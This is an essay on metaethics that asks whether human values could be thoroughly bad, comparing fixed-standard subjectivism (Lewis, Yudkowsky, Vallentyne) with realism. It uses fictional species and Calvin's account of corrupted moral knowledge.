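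Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, defends a view of this kind in "No License To Be Human" (2008). He argues that something isn't right just because human beings want it. On his view, "right" refers to things such as life, happiness and freedom, and would still refer to them if human beings stopped caring about them. He thinks the reason not to torture someone is what it does to the victim, and that human disapproval isn't a further reason. Blackburn says much the same, and both seem to be right about why torture is bad. But someone can agree with them and still ask why "right" refers to happiness and not to whatever the Varn enjoy.

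Fixing the standard handles imaginary changes in human nature well, but it rules out saying that our present values are bad at the deepest level. Many of our opinions could still be wrong, because Lewis's standard is what we would value after imagining things fully, and Yudkowsky also thinks we have not worked out everything our values imply. But the dispositions that set the standard cannot fail it, just as the first king's arm, which defines the unit, is always exactly one arm long. This is suspiciously convenient, because other species and our own descendants could have thoroughly bad values while we could not.

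Lewis accepted this consequence. *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (Svavarsdóttir 2020) quotes his denial that values could differ from what we are disposed to value: "no such possibility exists". He challenged anyone who disagreed to describe such a case in detail. Svavarsdóttir mentions someone who is concerned about having very clean surroundings but doubts that cleanliness has great value. Lewis could reply that this person doesn't want to want cleanliness as much as she does. Svavarsdóttir also thinks theology can supply the detail Lewis asked for. Presumably a believer could describe a world in which God's purposes make something valuable although no human being would ever be disposed to value it. This story counts against Lewis as long as it makes sense, even if it is false, and it makes sense to most people. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not captured our ordinary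 concept of value, though his theory might be a good proposal for reforming it.

It is also unclear which of our responses the standard should use. Koons describes a massacre by soldiers at a Tibetan monastery, after which a surviving monk expressed deep sadness for the stain on the soldiers' souls rather than for his dead companions. Other people would feel anger or disgust, and Koons thinks all these feelings are appropriate. He infers that no particular emotion makes the killing wrong, and that our emotions are different ways of responding to a wrong that is already there. Lewis avoids some of this difficulty by relying on what we want to want instead of on an emotion, but people may differ in that too. Vallentyne allows that an act may be neither permissible nor impermissible if the people whose responses count disagree about it. If severe and forgiving people both help to set the standard,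 the question of whether humanity as a whole is morally bad may likewise have no definite answer.

### Privileging the speaker

Lewis's objection to fixing the standard still applies, because the Varn can fix their word for "good" to their own values. But Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. He invented a species called the Pebblesorters, who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. A commenter in *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics* summarizes his view as the claim that primality is what Pebblesorters value and morality is what human beings value. On this view, the Pebblesorters don't disagree with us about morality, because they are interested in something else. This is plausible for creatures who pile up pebbles, but less satisfying for the Varn, because if we tried to rescue their victims, we and the Varn would disagree about what should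 happen to the victims. Stevenson would call this a disagreement in attitude, and fixing the meaning of "good" doesn't help either side win it.

Vallentyne draws a different conclusion, that a fixed standard is really an objective one. He compares "wrong" with "water". We identify water as the clear stuff in our rivers, but what we identify is H2O, and it would be H2O even if nobody drank it and something else filled the rivers. His argument about wrongness runs roughly as follows:

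1. Our actual dispositions lead us to disapprove of acts because of certain features, such as causing pain for fun.
2. If the standard is fixed to those dispositions, an act is wrong in any possible situation if and only if it has one of those features.
3. Properties that necessarily belong to the same things are the same property.
4. So wrongness is the property of having one of those features, and it doesn't depend on anyone's responses.

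The third step relies on the criterion from Streumer's argument for error theory, which is just as controversial here. Vallentyne accepts that some ways of counting properties don't fit it. Even if we accept the step, our attitudes still explain why we call these features wrong and not the features that offend the Varn. A realist thinks that cruelty horrifies a clear-sighted person because it is wrong. According to Koons, the theories he criticises reverse this, making cruelty wrong because it would horrify us. Fixing the standard to our actual responses doesn't change this order of explanation.

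The fixed standard therefore privileges the speaker. Whether this is a fault depends on what we want from a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an act may have both the property of displeasing an ideal observer and the property of being one that drunken Vikings would cheer. Calling one of these properties "moral wrongness" doesn't give anybody a reason to care about it. The Varn could accept that their conduct is evil in the human sense and be no more troubled than we are by breaking the rules of Pebblesorting. *Subjectivism and moral authority* raises a similar doubt with the example of men who go out looking for trouble because they are bored. We want to tell them that they must not hurt anyone, and saying only that our values forbid it seems too weak.

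Bernard Williams would have been less worried about privileging ourselves. In *The Human Prejudice*, he imagines benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and asks the human beings who agree with them which side they are on. He doubted that our importance, or lack of it, was simply a fact from any point of view outside human life. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants us to give up on humanity, but not to a victim of human cruelty, such as a pig on a factory farm, whose suffering may matter even if human values give it little weight.

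### The corrupt judge

Realists can say that the Varn's values are bad and that ours might be too, because they don't think the standard depends on anyone's values. But they have a matching problem, since the people who condemn humanity are human:

1. If human beings are thoroughly corrupt, their moral judgment is unreliable.
2. Human beings made the judgment that human beings are thoroughly corrupt.
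3. So anyone who accepts that judgment has a reason not to trust it.

The judgment could still be true, just as a broken thermometer may happen to show the right temperature. If realism is true, a species could be thoroughly corrupt even though none of its members could know it. A Varn who believed in objective values might wonder whether cruelty was really good, but all her moral convictions would support the view that it was. So a realist can describe total corruption without contradiction, but she can't claim to have discovered it in her own species by using her own moral sense.

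Many Christian theologians have faced this problem, because they believe that sin damages moral knowledge as well as the will. In his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (1559), John Calvin compares the pagan philosophers' knowledge of God to what a traveller in a field at night sees by a flash of lightning. He sees everything for a moment, but is in the dark again before he can take a step. Calvin thought better of people's moral knowledge, believing that God had left them enough to deprive them of any excuse and that they went wrong mostly when they applied it to themselves. An adulterer, for example, condemns adultery in general but makes an exception for his own. When later Calvinists spoke of "total depravity", they meant that sin has damaged every part of a person, not that every part is as bad as it could be.

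If Calvin is right, people can know that they are sinful by applying the general principles that have survived and by learning from scripture what their own judgment misses. But believers have to decide which book is the word of God and what it means, and if they use their own judgment, they are relying on something that sin has damaged. Calvin answers that the Holy Spirit repairs it. Some people could come to know that they are corrupt this way, but someone who wrongly believes that God has repaired their judgment may feel as certain as someone whose judgment God has repaired.

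A realist without religious beliefs has to rely on something like Calvin's first answer, that people can recognise a standard without living up to it. A judge who takes bribes may know that bribery is wrong, and she may be right when she sentences another judge for it. In the opening paper of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith uses Philippa Foot's work to draw a similar distinction between recognising a norm and embracing it. A man may know that etiquette requires him to answer a third-person letter in the third person, but reply in the first person because he doesn't care about etiquette. Smith also quotes Michael Stocker's observation that a person in despair may see all the good there is to do but lack the will to do any of it.

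Smith thinks moral judgment and motivation are more closely connected than this suggests. He argues that someone who judges an act right but has no motive to do it is irrational. He adds that despair and apathy can also keep people from making ordinary inferences. If so, a badly damaged will may damage judgment too. But most people feel some inclination to do what they think is right, even when they don't do it, so on Smith's view ordinary hypocrites can still judge themselves.

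The distinction between recognising and embracing a standard therefore solves the problem only if human beings are weak or hypocritical, not if their values are bad. The judge who takes bribes can condemn herself because she understands justice. If she thought justice meant favouring the rich, she could examine her conscience and find nothing wrong with her verdicts.

People whose values are partly corrupt fall between these cases, and they can use some of their values to criticise the rest. The abolitionists appealed to feelings of sympathy and fairness that many slaveholders shared but did not apply to slaves. A realist can say that the abolitionists used sound moral knowledge to correct a corrupt opinion. A subjectivist can say that slaveholders were failing values that went deeper than their support for slavery. The realist and the subjectivist can therefore make much the same accusations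 against human beings, and both need some human values to be sound. The realist can add that even those values might be bad, but she can't produce evidence of this without relying on other values.

A misanthrope might answer that we should trust a verdict that goes against our interests, just as courts often give weight to a confession. This is a good reply if the main fault in human judgment is that we excuse ourselves. But condemning humanity can also flatter people who quietly exempt themselves or enjoy having seen through everyone else.

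Someone who condemns humanity for its cruelty to animals has to trust the human ability to see that the cruelty is wrong. That ability is to our credit, since the Varn have nothing like it. But it also means that many human beings who do wrong know it, and so lack the excuse the Varn have. The Varn's values are much worse than ours, but they sincerely think they are doing right.
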